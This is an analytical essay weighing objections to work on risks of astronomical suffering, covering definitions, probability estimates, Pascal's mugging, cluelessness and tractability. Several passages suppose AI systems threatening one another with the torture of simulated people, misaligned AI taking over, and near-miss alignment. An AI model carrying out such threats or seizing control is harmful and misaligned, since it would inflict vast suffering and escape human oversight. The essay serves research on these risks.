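# Objections to work on risks of astronomical suffering: probability, tractability and information hazards

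## What s-risks are and which claims are in dispute

An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk that the future will contain suffering in cosmically significant amounts, far more than has existed on Earth so far. The idea comes from debates about the very long-term future, such as what would follow if humans or their machines settled other star systems, or if computer programs became able to feel pain. An s-risk differs from an existential risk, or x-risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, but it would cause far less suffering than the term s-risk describes.

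Tobias Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. An agential s-risk involves somebody who wants to cause harm, such as a dictator who uses advanced technology to torture a hated group on an enormous scale. In an incidental s-risk, the suffering is a by-product that nobody wants. Factory farming is a present-day analogue, and a future version might be a company that trains vast numbers of sentient programs with painful feedback because they learn faster that way. A natural s-risk needs no powerful agent. For example, wild animals might be suffering from hunger, disease and predation on a great many planets. (If humans had put the animals there, Baumann would class the case as incidental.) He worries least about the natural type, since nobody has found any sign of life elsewhere. He offers all his examples as informed guesses and thinks that together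 they may cover only a small fraction of s-risks.

### Where the idea came from

The standard statement of the concept is the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, who credited Brian Tomasik with essentially coining the term in 2013. They argued that people who think about the far future usually picture either extinction or utopia and forget that humanity could survive and still produce something terrible. They compared preventing extinction to buying tickets in a lottery of possible futures. A few tickets pay out utopia, many pay out happiness with some serious suffering, and some pay out unprecedented suffering. They argued that people who care especially about suffering should spend less on buying tickets and more on removing the worst ones from the draw.

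A year later Max Daniel brought the idea to a wider audience at a Boston conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. His talk, *S-risks* (Daniel, 2017), plotted risks by how many individuals an outcome would affect and how bad it would be for each of them. It placed s-risks at the far end of both scales, roughly as severe as factory farming but much larger in scope. Daniel opened with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which an operator wants a digital copy of a woman to run her owner's smart home. When she refuses, he speeds up her time so that she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Daniel said this was not an s-risk, because it had only one victim. He used the story to illustrate that severe suffering can come out of a conflict without any sadism, since the operator takes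 no pleasure in her pain and only wants her to comply.

Daniel spoke for the Foundational Research Institute, the earlier name of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). Volunteers started the organisation in July 2013. According to its *Transparency* page, it developed as a project of a Swiss charity, the Effective Altruism Foundation, and became an independent British charity at the end of 2021. Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded the second group in the field, the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), in 2020 (EA Forum, *Center for Reducing Suffering*). Both groups are small. CLR set out to raise $400,000 towards its 2026 budget (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025), while CRS expected to need at least $200,000 for the coming year (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2025).

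The two groups share a goal but pursue it differently. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) concentrates on advanced AI, and its *About us* page lists harmful propensities in AI systems and failures of cooperation between them as its current focus. If two powerful systems threaten each other, one of them might carry out a threat that involves suffering on a huge scale. The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) works on earlier causes. Its *Strategic plan* lists the obstacles it wants to remove, beginning with society's lack of moral concern for beings who have no political voice. CRS puts its effort into ethics, policy and building a community that can still act decades from now, and it describes itself in the plan as agnostic about how best to influence powerful AI. An objection to one programme may therefore not apply to the other. For example, doubts about whether anyone can foresee how future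 AI systems will bargain do little to weaken the case for a campaign for wider moral concern, although that campaign has uncertainties of its own.

### The change of definition

The 2016 essay originally defined an s-risk as any event that would bring about suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering Earth had seen. This standard is absolute, so a large enough population would meet it almost regardless of what its members' lives were like. Critics within effective altruism gave the example of a civilisation spread across most of the reachable stars, happy in nearly every respect, in which one person in 100 billion gets a headache each year. With enough people, the headaches would add up to more suffering than Earth's entire history contains, and the definition would put this near-utopia in the same category as a universe of unending torture.

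The critics argued that the early definition of s-risk did not match the older concept of existential risk. An existential catastrophe has to be drastic relative to what humanity could have achieved. If existential risk were defined the way s-risk first was, it would include a delay of a few minutes in settling space that cost a civilisation one star system out of 10²⁰, which nobody would call an existential risk. Althaus and Gloor instead criticised the concept of existential risk, because it groups extinction with futures full of misery, which many moral views regard as far worse. Both criticisms are fair, and they are compatible.

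Daniel's version of the definition required "severe" suffering, which on a plain reading excludes the headaches. It would still have included a wonderful universe with a tiny proportion of people in agony, so the word does not fully solve the problem.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) later redefined s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. Expected suffering is the average amount of suffering across possible futures, weighted by each future's probability. CLR counts only "action-relevant" suffering, so that suffering in unreachable parts of the universe does not dominate the comparison. Gloor gave two reasons for the revision, and *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* adopted the new wording in 2022 because of them. First, the old label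 seemed to imply that someone ought to prevent a utopia whose inhabitants still get headaches, which its users had never intended and many readers found off-putting. Second, if the term covered things that even a person devoted to reducing suffering would ignore, people would conclude that s-risks in general do not matter much.

Gloor's second reason raises the suspicion that "s-risks are important" is true by definition, since people would be choosing the definition so that whatever falls under it is important. How far this is right depends on an ambiguity in the new wording. Suppose the expected total of future suffering is 1,000 units, and some event would create a million units but has only a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. If the definition compares the suffering the event would create if it happened with the expected total, the event is a thousand times larger and clearly an s-risk.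 If it instead compares the event's expected contribution, which is a thousandth of a unit, the event does not count. This second reading builds probability into the term, so a sceptic who thinks terrible futures are very unlikely would have to make the awkward claim that no s-risks exist.

The first reading is better because it specifies only the size of the suffering and leaves its likelihood open. Gloor has accepted that this is probably the best way to read the definition. However, nobody can apply the term on this reading without a forecast of future suffering. CLR's essay still classes as an s-risk an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future with 10³⁵ happy ones. That followed directly from the old wording, but under the new wording it follows only if the expected total of future suffering is not vastly larger than the misery of 10²⁵ beings, and the essay gives no figure for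 that total.

CRS still uses the simpler test of scale. Baumann requires several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists now, so he does not count today's factory farms as an s-risk that has already happened. The choice of wording makes no difference for the futures at the centre of the dispute, in which intense suffering fills a large part of an enormous civilisation.

### From a terrible outcome to a reason to act

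A risk can meet either definition without being worth a donor's money. Daniel himself rejected the argument that the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks, s-risks are the worst risks, and so the best thing to do is to prevent s-risks. He said the first premise is false because "worst" covers only scope and severity. The worst imaginable risk may have a probability of zero or be impossible to reduce. Daniel therefore added the criteria of probability, tractability (how much of the problem extra effort can be expected to solve) and neglectedness (how little other people are already doing).

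Work on s-risks may also have harmful side effects. The Center for Reducing Suffering warns on its *About us* page that efforts to reduce suffering could end up causing more harm than they prevent. Simon Knutsson (2025) observes in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* that measures against one risk may increase another. Even discussing s-risks could do harm, since a description of how to make a terrible threat might reach someone willing to make it.

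These judgements form a chain. Let *p* be the probability of the outcome, *S* the suffering it would contain, *r* the share of the risk that a piece of work removes, and *h* the share that the same work adds by accident. The expected benefit is then

*p* × *S* × (*r* − *h*).

Neglectedness affects *r*, because the first few people to study a problem can usually achieve more than the hundredth. Suppose a donor could either spend a sum of money on a proven programme today, preventing 10,000 years of extreme suffering, or use it to fund s-risk research. The first row of the table gives assumptions under which the research is easily the better choice, and each later row changes one figure.

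| Assumption changed | *p* | *S* (years of extreme suffering) | *r* | *h* | Expected years prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 1 billion |
| Outcome almost impossible | 1 in a trillion | 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Outcome much milder | 1 in 100 | 10⁶ | 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Work almost useless | 1 in 100 | 10¹⁵ | 1 in a trillion | 0 | 10 |
| Work backfires | 1 in 100 | 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | minus 1 billion |

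If the other figures stay as they are in the first row, a low enough probability, severity or tractability makes the proven programme the better use of the money. Backfiring is worse, since the donor would then do better not to spend the money at all. In the last row, this happens even though the research adds only two ten-thousandths to the risk, an amount too small to measure.

A defender of s-risk work can answer the second row by raising the stakes. If 10³⁰ replaces 10¹⁵, the research comes out ahead again, at a probability of one in a trillion. Whether a huge stake should outweigh such a tiny probability is itself disputed, and Daniel denied that the case for s-risk work depends on it. The formula also simplifies the real decision, because each type of s-risk has its own chain and one project may make one type less likely and another more likely.

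### How much suffering outweighs happiness

Some people reject s-risk work regardless of these figures because they disagree about how to weigh suffering against happiness. CLR and CRS both hold suffering-focused views, which give reducing suffering special weight over creating happiness. Classical utilitarians, who give equal amounts of the two equal weight, may think that the happiness of a flourishing galaxy would outweigh a good deal of misery, and that the first priority is to make sure such a future is possible.

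The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay makes the disagreement precise with an exchange rate. This is the amount of happiness needed, by a given person's values, to make up for a given amount of suffering. Preventing extinction is good by those values only if the expected ratio of future happiness to future suffering is higher than the exchange rate. Suppose someone would accept one second of extreme suffering only in return for ten years of bliss. Ten years contain about 315 million seconds, so this person's rate is roughly 300 million to one, which sounds high enough to make almost any large future a disaster.

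Even at this demanding rate, the future could contain enough happiness to outweigh its suffering. The essay gives an example with ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one. If all of them live equally long, with the happy ones in bliss and the unhappy ones in agony, there is about thirty times as much happiness as the rate requires. Some prominent effective altruists privately estimated a ratio of a million to one, which the essay considers far too high. At that ratio, the future would contain only about 1/300 of the happiness required. So even someone who accepts this extreme moral premise needs a forecast to judge whether the future will be good.

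People also dispute where such rates come from. Althaus and Gloor suspect that pain is easier to produce than anything people would value highly, because human values are complicated and only a small share of possible arrangements of matter would satisfy them. The reply is that this may be true only of present-day humans, and that future minds could differ from ours in ways that make bliss as easy to create as agony. In that case, an estimate that bad futures can be a million times worse than good ones are good loses its support. Appeals to evolution don't favour either side. Evolution explains why animals cling to life even when their lives are miserable, which suffering-focused thinkers take as a reason to distrust that attachment, but it explains our horror of intense pain just as well.

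People who weigh happiness and suffering equally can still want to reduce s-risks, since almost every moral view counts a universe of torture as a calamity. But they will tend to give the work lower priority, and Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* accepts part of their reasoning. It says that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction, which limits the value of the work for anyone who expects a highly positive future.

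Someone who counts only suffering can set aside the happiness lost if humanity goes extinct, but has to compare s-risk work with every other way of reducing suffering, including a campaign against factory farms this year. That person can share all of CLR's values and still refuse to fund it because they think that the feared futures are too improbable, that nobody knows how to prevent them, or that trying might make them worse.

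## Judging how likely s-risks are

The simplest reason to doubt that s-risks deserve funding is that almost nobody wants them to happen. A very powerful AI with a goal picked at random from all the goals a machine could have might cover planets in solar panels or compute digits of pi forever. Very few such goals would fill the universe with bliss or agony, since either outcome needs minds of a particular kind in a particular state. But many people are trying to bring about the good outcome, or something close to it, and hardly anybody is trying to bring about the bad one. The sceptic concludes that wonderful futures are far more likely than terrible ones.

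People who work on s-risks accept much of this. Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, grants that few people other than malevolent actors want to cause harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide cites the same incentives and the lack of direct evidence as reasons to expect s-risks to be very improbable. In an online question-and-answer session (AMA), Baumann guessed that people who prioritise s-risks differ from other longtermists more in their values than in their factual beliefs. Someone with Baumann's factual beliefs and the values of the philosopher Will MacAskill would probably not make s-risks a top priority.

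This argument compares the best possible futures with the worst possible ones, but an s-risk need not be anywhere near the worst. If a civilisation spread over a galaxy treated one in a thousand of its members horribly, the suffering would far exceed all the suffering in Earth's history, even though this outcome is not a narrow target. The career advice charity 80,000 Hours makes a similar distinction in its profile of s-risks. It thinks the future could well contain vastly more suffering than Earth has seen so far, particularly if the population is much larger, but guesses that outcomes worse than human extinction are much less likely than extinction itself. An estimate of the probability of s-risks is therefore hard to interpret unless its author says which of these outcomes it covers.

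### Suffering that nobody aims at

Factory farming shows that suffering can happen on a large scale even if nobody wants it. Farmers killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat in 1970 and about 70 billion in 2020, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, and the animals' suffering was never the purpose. Slavery was similar in that slaveholders mostly wanted cheap labour. The guide describes possible future cases in which a civilisation forces digital minds to do its computing, or runs simulations of evolution so detailed that the simulated animals feel pain.

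A sceptic can apply the narrow-target argument again. An AI that is indifferent to suffering has no reason to create minds that suffer or minds that enjoy themselves. This argument holds for an AI that only wants solar panels, but it fails if suffering minds are useful, or if minds that do useful work tend to suffer unless somebody makes an effort to prevent it. The guide leaves open how hard it would be to design digital workers that feel little or no pain. If it turns out to be very easy, an s-risk of this kind is unlikely by default, but if it is hard, some of their owners may not bother. Indifference could also cause suffering without digital minds. Settlers who value untouched nature might seed other planets with wildlife and leave the animals to hunger and predators, as people mostly do on Earth.

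Threats are a different case, because whoever makes one intends the suffering but doesn't want it for its own sake. One objection to the idea that threats could lead to s-risks is that threatening to torture a trillion simulated people wouldn't influence an AI that cares only about paperclips. If most AIs that escape human control have goals like this, a war between them might destroy many paperclip factories without causing much suffering.

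The reply is that some AIs might partly share our values. An AI trained to look after people, and which mostly does, might respond to a threat to torture them. Only the target has to care, so a paperclip AI could use this threat against such a rival, though the threat would not work in reverse. This makes the route possible in principle, but only if such an AI exists and several other conditions hold. Powerful AIs with different goals have to coexist, one has to make the threat, the other has to refuse, and the first then has to carry it out. Carrying it out leaves both worse off than a deal would have. The guide's answer is that human wars also leave both sides worse off and still happen, and that the known causes of conflict between rational people would apply to AIs too. For example, an AI may wrongly think its opponent is bluffing. But in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case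 outcomes?* (2021), even Baumann, a founder of one of the two groups in the field, considers it "very unlikely" that anyone will carry out threats on a large scale.

### The numbers people have given

Dawn Drescher, an effective altruist who ranks s-risks from AI above the problem of aligning AI with human values, has given one of the few explicit estimates. Drescher put the chance of a multipolar takeoff, in which several powerful AIs emerge at about the same time, at perhaps 90%, and thought s-risks might be 1 to 10% as likely as that. Multiplying the two gives 0.9 to 9%. Drescher's overall estimate was a wider range, 0.1 to 10%, for the period up to shortly after superintelligence arrives.

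The 90% estimate has some reasoning behind it. Drescher was writing when GPT-4 was new, and took the slow progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as a sign that no single system would get far ahead of the rest. The 1 to 10% estimate has much less support. Drescher argued that one failure of coordination could start a war, and that an AI with only 1% of the others' power might be enough to disrupt cooperation. That is a reason to think war more likely, but it doesn't show how often a war would lead to suffering on a cosmic scale. Drescher had already labelled the estimate a wild guess before a reader called it high. All these figures are guesses, and are best used as a record of what someone deeply worried about s-risks believes.

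Surveys of existential risk don't give a separate probability for s-risks. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey of AI researchers gives a median of 5% in 2023 for outcomes similar to human extinction, with 10% on one version of the question. The question was about "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)", which could include both extinction and suffering on a vast scale. In February 2026, 59 people attending a meeting on existential risk gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. That question did not separate out suffering either, and most people who go to such meetings already think the danger is serious. Someone who accepted the researchers' 5% and also 80,000 Hours' guess that worse-than-extinction outcomes are much less likely might end up below 1%, but couldn't tell from those estimates how far below.

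The nearest thing to survey evidence on suffering as a by-product is *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025). In early 2025, Caviola and Saad asked 67 researchers and forecasters about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible, 73% that someone will eventually create them, and 65% that this happens by 2100. Assuming the first digital mind arrives by 2040, the median estimate was that within five years of its arrival digital minds would have as much capacity for welfare, good or bad, as a billion humans.

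The people surveyed therefore think one precondition for s-risks is more likely than not. They disagreed about whether the lives of digital minds would be good or bad overall, but leaned slightly towards good. The optimists pointed to deliberate design for well-being, and the pessimists to neglect, mistreatment and suffering during training. Even if the overall balance were slightly positive, digital minds could still suffer a great deal in total. But a population equivalent to a billion humans is far from astronomical. Caviola and Saad also warn that they probably over-sampled people who find digital minds plausible or important, so the 73% may be too high as an estimate of wider expert opinion.

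### Many routes to disaster

Because there is so little evidence about any single scenario, defenders of s-risk work often appeal to the number of scenarios. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* describes s-risks as "disjunctive", meaning that any one of many routes would be enough to bring one about, so humanity would have to avoid them all. Even if digital minds proved impossible, industrial animal farming could still spread to other planets, or a permanent tyranny could arise.

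If five routes could lead to disaster, the probability that at least one does depends on how likely each is to do so and how correlated they are.

| Probability of each route | If the five are independent | If they all stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | 1% |
| 1 in a million | about 5 in a million | 1 in a million |

The 4.9% comes from multiplying the five 0.99 chances of escape (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951) and subtracting the result from 1. Independence between the routes raises the combined probability, but five routes make disaster at most about five times as likely as one.

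Real routes probably fall between the two columns, because they share conditions. Most of the scenarios need an enormous population, for example, and many people expect that to require settling space. Suppose settling space has only a 2% chance of happening and, if it happens, each of the five routes has an independent 50% chance. Each route still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is now 1.9%, and adding more routes could never raise it above 2%. Baumann's partial answer is that even a civilisation confined to Earth could contain vast numbers of sentient beings. That weakens the connection between the routes but doesn't remove it.

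The number of routes is also easy to inflate. Anyone can turn one route into ten by describing ten versions of it, each with only a share of the original probability. The disjunction argument does show that refuting one scenario doesn't refute the whole category, so a critic who shows that AI blackmail is far-fetched still has to address factory farming in space. But it doesn't establish whether the routes have a chance of one in a hundred or one in a million, and the case for working on s-risks depends largely on that difference.

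### Pascal's mugging and the problem of the threshold

In the example from the previous section, s-risk research and the proven programme prevent equal amounts of suffering when the chance of disaster is one in ten million. Five routes to disaster, each with a one-in-a-million chance, would put the total well above that threshold. If the imagined suffering were greater, the threshold would be even lower.

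Many people distrust reasoning in which enormous stakes outweigh tiny probabilities, and philosophers' standard example is Pascal's mugging. In the version in Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), a stranger asks for a little money and promises to use magic to provide a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But if the chance of truth is above zero and there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, the stranger can give paying the higher expected value by promising enough days. Kosonen also gives a grimmer version, in which Satan offers humanity a minute chance of an immense paradise in exchange for fifty years of torture for everyone on Earth, and renews the offer each time the gamble fails. A strict maximiser of expected value accepts every time. If enormous numbers are what draw someone to s-risk work, the same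 reasoning could lead them to accept a near-certainty of mass torture.

One response is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, but it is hard to choose the threshold. The Marquis de Condorcet proposed ignoring chances of around one in 100,000, the mathematician Émile Borel one in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton one in two quadrillion. Condorcet would therefore ignore a risk of five in a million that Borel would count. The result also depends on how one divides the outcomes. If someone splits that same risk into fifty scenarios with a probability of one in ten million each, Borel's rule excludes all of them, although the total risk has not changed.

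Kosonen also examines how people who ignore small chances can be open to a "money pump", a series of trades that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Putting a ceiling on how much value an outcome can have also avoids the mugging. However, Kosonen shows that if total value is the sum of everyone's well-being, a ceiling can favour options that are better for no one and worse for some.

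Whether the odds are too small to act on also depends on whether they are measured for society or for a single donor. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill have suggested that a billion dollars of well-targeted spending would have at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI, though no comparable figure exists for s-risks. They point out that people sensibly wear a helmet to reduce a one-in-a-million risk of death, so acting on such odds doesn't look fanatical for society as a whole. But if the effect is proportional to the money, a donor giving $1,000 has a one in 100 billion chance of making the difference, which both Condorcet and Borel would ignore.

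The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that s-risks are too likely for the comparison with Pascal's mugging to apply, and does not defend paying the mugger. It argues that many routes could lead to s-risks, the mechanisms are familiar, technology keeps adding new ways to cause harm, and future populations could be huge. It admits that nobody can calculate the probability but considers it unreasonable to treat it as negligible. Baumann also finds it hard to argue that the chance is small enough to cancel out the scale, but sees "a fine line" between taking expected value seriously and falling for Pascal's mugging.

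### Thorstad's objection to "nontrivial" probabilities

In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2025) criticizes this style of reply, which he calls the nontrivial probability gambit. A defender of a bold claim about the future gives little new evidence for it and says only that it deserves some modest probability, such as 1%, which is enough when the stakes are astronomical. Thorstad is criticizing the case for preventing extinction, which often relies on the idea that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will then be safe for a very long time. But his criticism applies almost unchanged to s-risks.

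Thorstad replies that a bold claim doesn't deserve a 1% probability by default. There are countless detailed stories about the far future, and most of them exclude one another. Their probabilities can't add up to more than one, so most must be tiny. For example, Thorstad imagines a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and would give it less than one chance in 10¹⁰⁰. The right response to such a story is to show that it is implausible, rather than to invent a rival story in which everyone enjoys carols. Thorstad adds that the probability shrinks quickly when an argument relies on several such claims. If it needs three separate assumptions, each with a 1% chance even if the others hold, the chance that all three are true is one in a million.

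Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticised, replied that the 1% only illustrated how expected value works. Yetter-Chappell argued that an unproven claim can still matter a great deal, and that it is a mistake to dismiss one merely because the arguments for it are inconclusive. Yetter-Chappell also thought the carols were nowhere near as credible as the claim under dispute. Both are right in substance, and they agree on more than the tone of the exchange suggests. A risk should not be ignored because confidence in it is low, or considered likely because the stakes are large. The claim that the probability of s-risks is "not negligible" therefore needs its own support. Of the reasons the Center for Reducing Suffering gives, the appeal to familiar mechanisms supports it best, while population size and technology mainly show how bad things could get.

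### How far to trust the scenarios

Scenarios produced by s-risk researchers warrant caution because of how the work began. Most altruistic research starts from a problem that somebody has noticed, but Gloor says that he and others started from a class of outcomes that would be overwhelmingly bad, then looked for ways they might occur. Gloor admits that this invites confirmation bias, because a person who looks for reasons why something could happen will usually find some.

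Searching for the most dangerous scenarios also invites the winner's curse. Suppose researchers estimate the danger of a hundred scenarios, and all the estimates contain random errors. The top-ranked scenario probably ranks there partly because its error was on the high side, so its true danger is likely to be lower than the estimate. This happens even if every researcher is careful and unbiased. A sensible reader will therefore lower the estimate, and lower it further the longer it took to find the scenario.

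This worry applies much less to factory farming and war, since nobody had to go looking for them. They show that indifference and conflict can produce suffering on a large scale among people who mostly think of themselves as decent. They don't show that the scale will keep growing. Cultivated meat might end factory farming, and people have come to care about a wider range of beings over time. A familiar mechanism also isn't enough to make an extreme version of it likely. Baumann observes that one can tell equally plausible stories about a third world war or other supercatastrophes, and doubts that the stories about threats between AIs are any better supported. It therefore seems fair to give by-product scenarios more credence than threat scenarios, though history is much better evidence for the mechanism than for suffering on an astronomical scale.

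Defenders sometimes argue that rare extremes deserve most of the attention anyway, because the harm from disasters, such as deaths in war, tends to follow a "fat-tailed" distribution, in which a few cases are vastly larger than the rest. Baumann tests this idea by asking what share of expected suffering lies in the worst 1% of futures. If the amount of suffering is the product of many independent factors, such as how well the powerful cooperate and what they value, it follows a lognormal distribution. That share then depends only on σ, which measures how widely the amount of suffering varies between futures.

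| σ | Gini coefficient (0 = evenly spread, 1 = all in one case) | Share of expected suffering in the worst 1% of futures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 75% |

Nobody knows the value of σ for the future. Baumann concludes that a significant fraction of resources should go to the worst cases and the rest to other futures.

Even a very fat tail can contain many different things. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* gives the example of English word frequency. In a standard collection of American texts, 135 words account for half of the text. That is only 0.27% of the vocabulary, but 135 separate sources of suffering would be far too many for a plan built around one or two scenarios. Similarly, the richest 1% of Americans are more than three million people who made their money in many different industries. So a donor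 can believe that the worst futures matter most and still distrust every specific scenario, but that position gives little support to a project aimed at just one.

### Checking a single scenario

There are better tests of a new scenario's likelihood than whether it sounds like science fiction. In one such scenario, an AI built to maximize paperclips tortures simulated people because a rival refused its demands.

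1. Fix the outcome. How many victims are there, for how long, and is the result worse than extinction or only worse than history so far?
2. List the conditions and give each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Here several AIs must share power, one must care about suffering, simulated people must be able to suffer, another AI must make the threat, its target must refuse, and the threatener must follow through on a cosmic scale. At 50% each, the six come to 1.6%. At 10% each, they come to one in a million.
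3. Look for precedents, and keep the mechanism apart from the scale. Hostage-taking is ancient, but no one has ever taken a trillion hostages.
4. Find out how the scenario arose. If someone was searching for the worst thing that could happen, lower the estimate.
5. Tell the opposite story in as much detail. AIs able to foresee such threats might also agree in advance never to make them.
6. Divide the final probability by a thousand and see whether the decision changes. If it does, the decision rests on a number that nobody knows to within a factor of a thousand.

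## Judging whether s-risks can be reduced

A donor who has estimated the probability of an s-risk still needs to know how much a piece of work would reduce it. Gloor acknowledges that this is hard to judge. S-risks from AI would mostly come some time after transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To prevent one, people acting today would have to foresee what that transition produces, how the new systems will behave, and which present choices affect them. Nobody has shown that even the best forecasters can predict that far ahead in that much detail. Gloor concludes that the reasons for expecting such an act to work are very fragile.

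Gloor still thinks the work is feasible, because knowing an agent's goal makes it partly predictable. Someone playing a much stronger chess program can't foresee its moves, but can foresee that it will try to win. Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide, adds that an AI with a goal has a reason to protect it, since it judges any proposed change by the goal it already has. So if people can influence what the first very powerful AIs want, or how those AIs treat rivals, that influence might survive events nobody foresaw. But this requires reliable methods for giving an AI a chosen disposition and knowledge of which dispositions make s-risks less likely, and researchers have little of either.

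DiGiovanni's guide suggests two other ways to reduce how far ahead people must predict. The first is to prevent conditions that might last for a very long time once they begin, such as a worldwide dictatorship enforced by machines. This requires predicting only whether an act makes such a condition less likely to begin, but it may be hard to tell which lasting conditions lead to s-risks, and the world could also drift into a bad one gradually. The second is to leave the problem to later generations, who will know more, and prepare them for it. That works only if they use their advantages well and still have power over what happens.

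80,000 Hours advises understanding the area well before trying to achieve anything substantive in it. It estimates that fewer than 50 people work explicitly on s-risks, and thinks so much uncertainty favours research and movement-building. Research can be worth funding even if no known intervention works. If it has a 5% chance of finding a way to remove one-thousandth of the risk, the expected reduction is one part in 20,000. In the donor's example from the first section (a 1 in 100 chance of 10¹⁵ years of extreme suffering), that would prevent an expected 500 million years of suffering. This assumes that the researchers could recognise a beneficial intervention if they found one.

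### The argument from unawareness

Some of the most serious doubts about that assumption come from inside CLR. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that caring equally about everyone, everywhere and at all times, gives people no reason to prefer one strategy to another, a problem called cluelessness. People haven't thought of many of the ways the future could go, and the possibilities they have thought of are vague. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers both a universe full of paperclips and one in which the AI leaves humans 1% of the reachable stars. One could give these versions weights of 0.8 and 0.2, or the reverse, and DiGiovanni sees nothing in the evidence to settle it. On DiGiovanni's rule, one act is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every weighting the evidence allows.

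Suppose a campaign for the welfare of digital minds is worth +2 if it stops people mistreating them, and −1 if public sympathy helps a dangerous AI gain power. A more modest project is worth +0.1 in either case, and doing nothing is worth zero.

| Weights (good scenario / bad scenario) | Campaign | Modest project |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.2 | +1.4 | +0.1 |
| 0.2 / 0.8 | −0.4 | +0.1 |

The campaign is better than doing nothing under one weighting and worse under the other, so the rule doesn't rank either above the other. The modest project is better than doing nothing under both weightings, but better than the campaign under only one. So even a donor who pays for years of research and finds the modest project can't say that it improves on the campaign they would otherwise have funded.

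Averaging the two weightings makes the campaign worth +0.5, but DiGiovanni objects that an equal split is as arbitrary as any other. The campaign has positive expected value whenever the good scenario has more than a one-third chance, so someone who could rule out lower chances would have a reason to act. Much therefore depends on how wide the range of reasonable weightings is. Greaves and MacAskill think it is narrow enough to justify some work on the far future. They deny that anyone could reasonably estimate that work on AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100.

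DiGiovanni replies that they underestimate how often such work could backfire. The possibilities people notice depend on their interests, whom they talk to and whether they want to act, so the known arguments are a sample biased in an unknown direction. Dividing the future into finer categories soon becomes unmanageable. Ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 categories, and someone would have to judge the good and harm in each.

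*Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* (Ajantaival, 2025) takes up a more general reply to cluelessness that Magnus Vinding offered in 2022. People in business, politics and games are often very unsure how things will turn out, yet can still identify strategies that do well in many situations. This shows that unforeseen possibilities needn't make every choice arbitrary. But a chess player learns which habits work by losing hundreds of games, and we have no comparable experience of civilisations settling space. DiGiovanni's argument is strong against confidence that a particular project will reduce s-risks. It is weaker as proof that no project could have a favourable balance, because the width of the range is itself a matter of judgement.

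The argument from unawareness also applies to much more than s-risks. A campaign for better treatment of hens has unknown effects on the far future too, so unawareness alone gives no reason to move money from s-risk research to hens. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), by Sylvester Kollin, Jesse Clifton, DiGiovanni and Nicolas Macé, which is listed on Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, offers such a reason. It proposes setting aside the consequences one is clueless about. In the "bottom-up" version, the donor ignores every being for whom it is unclear which option is better, and decides on behalf of the rest. In the "top-down" version, the donor looks for the largest groups for whom there is a clear answer and follows that answer. If the hens clearly benefit and the effect on future beings is unclear, the donor decides based on the benefit to the hens. The four researchers conclude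 that bracketing favours near-term causes.

The main objection is that bracketing can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Its proponents reply that it can be extended naturally to a series of choices without letting anyone make trades that guarantee a loss. The bottom-up version can also conflict with the principle that an option is better if its result is better in every possible case. A defender of s-risk work can also accept bracketing in full, because it excludes future beings from the calculation only while the donor is clueless about the effects on them. If a project reliably reduced an s-risk, the very large number of beings it spared would count again.

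### Robustness and AI alignment

CLR now divides the question of whether any project is that reliable into two. DiGiovanni, in *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, calls an intervention robust if the case for it does not depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate. Outcome robustness means that changing the target in the intended direction, such as lowering the chance of a war between AIs, would do good overall. Implementation robustness means that the intervention would change the target in that direction without side effects that outweigh the benefit. A disarmament campaign could have a good target but lack implementation robustness if it persuaded one side that the other was too weak to fight back.

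Work on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has trouble with both tests. If alignment succeeds, it could prevent s-risks that come from a hostile or indifferent AI. But a partial success might produce a near miss, an AI whose goals come close to human values but are wrong in a way that matters. An AI with the goal of keeping animals alive, whether or not they were in pain, could fill planets with suffering that a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to create. Gloor worries that progress in alignment may replace some failures that are far from human values with near misses. Even complete success would not rule out s-risks, because an obedient AI could belong to a sadist, or to a society that cares as little about digital minds as ours does about chickens.

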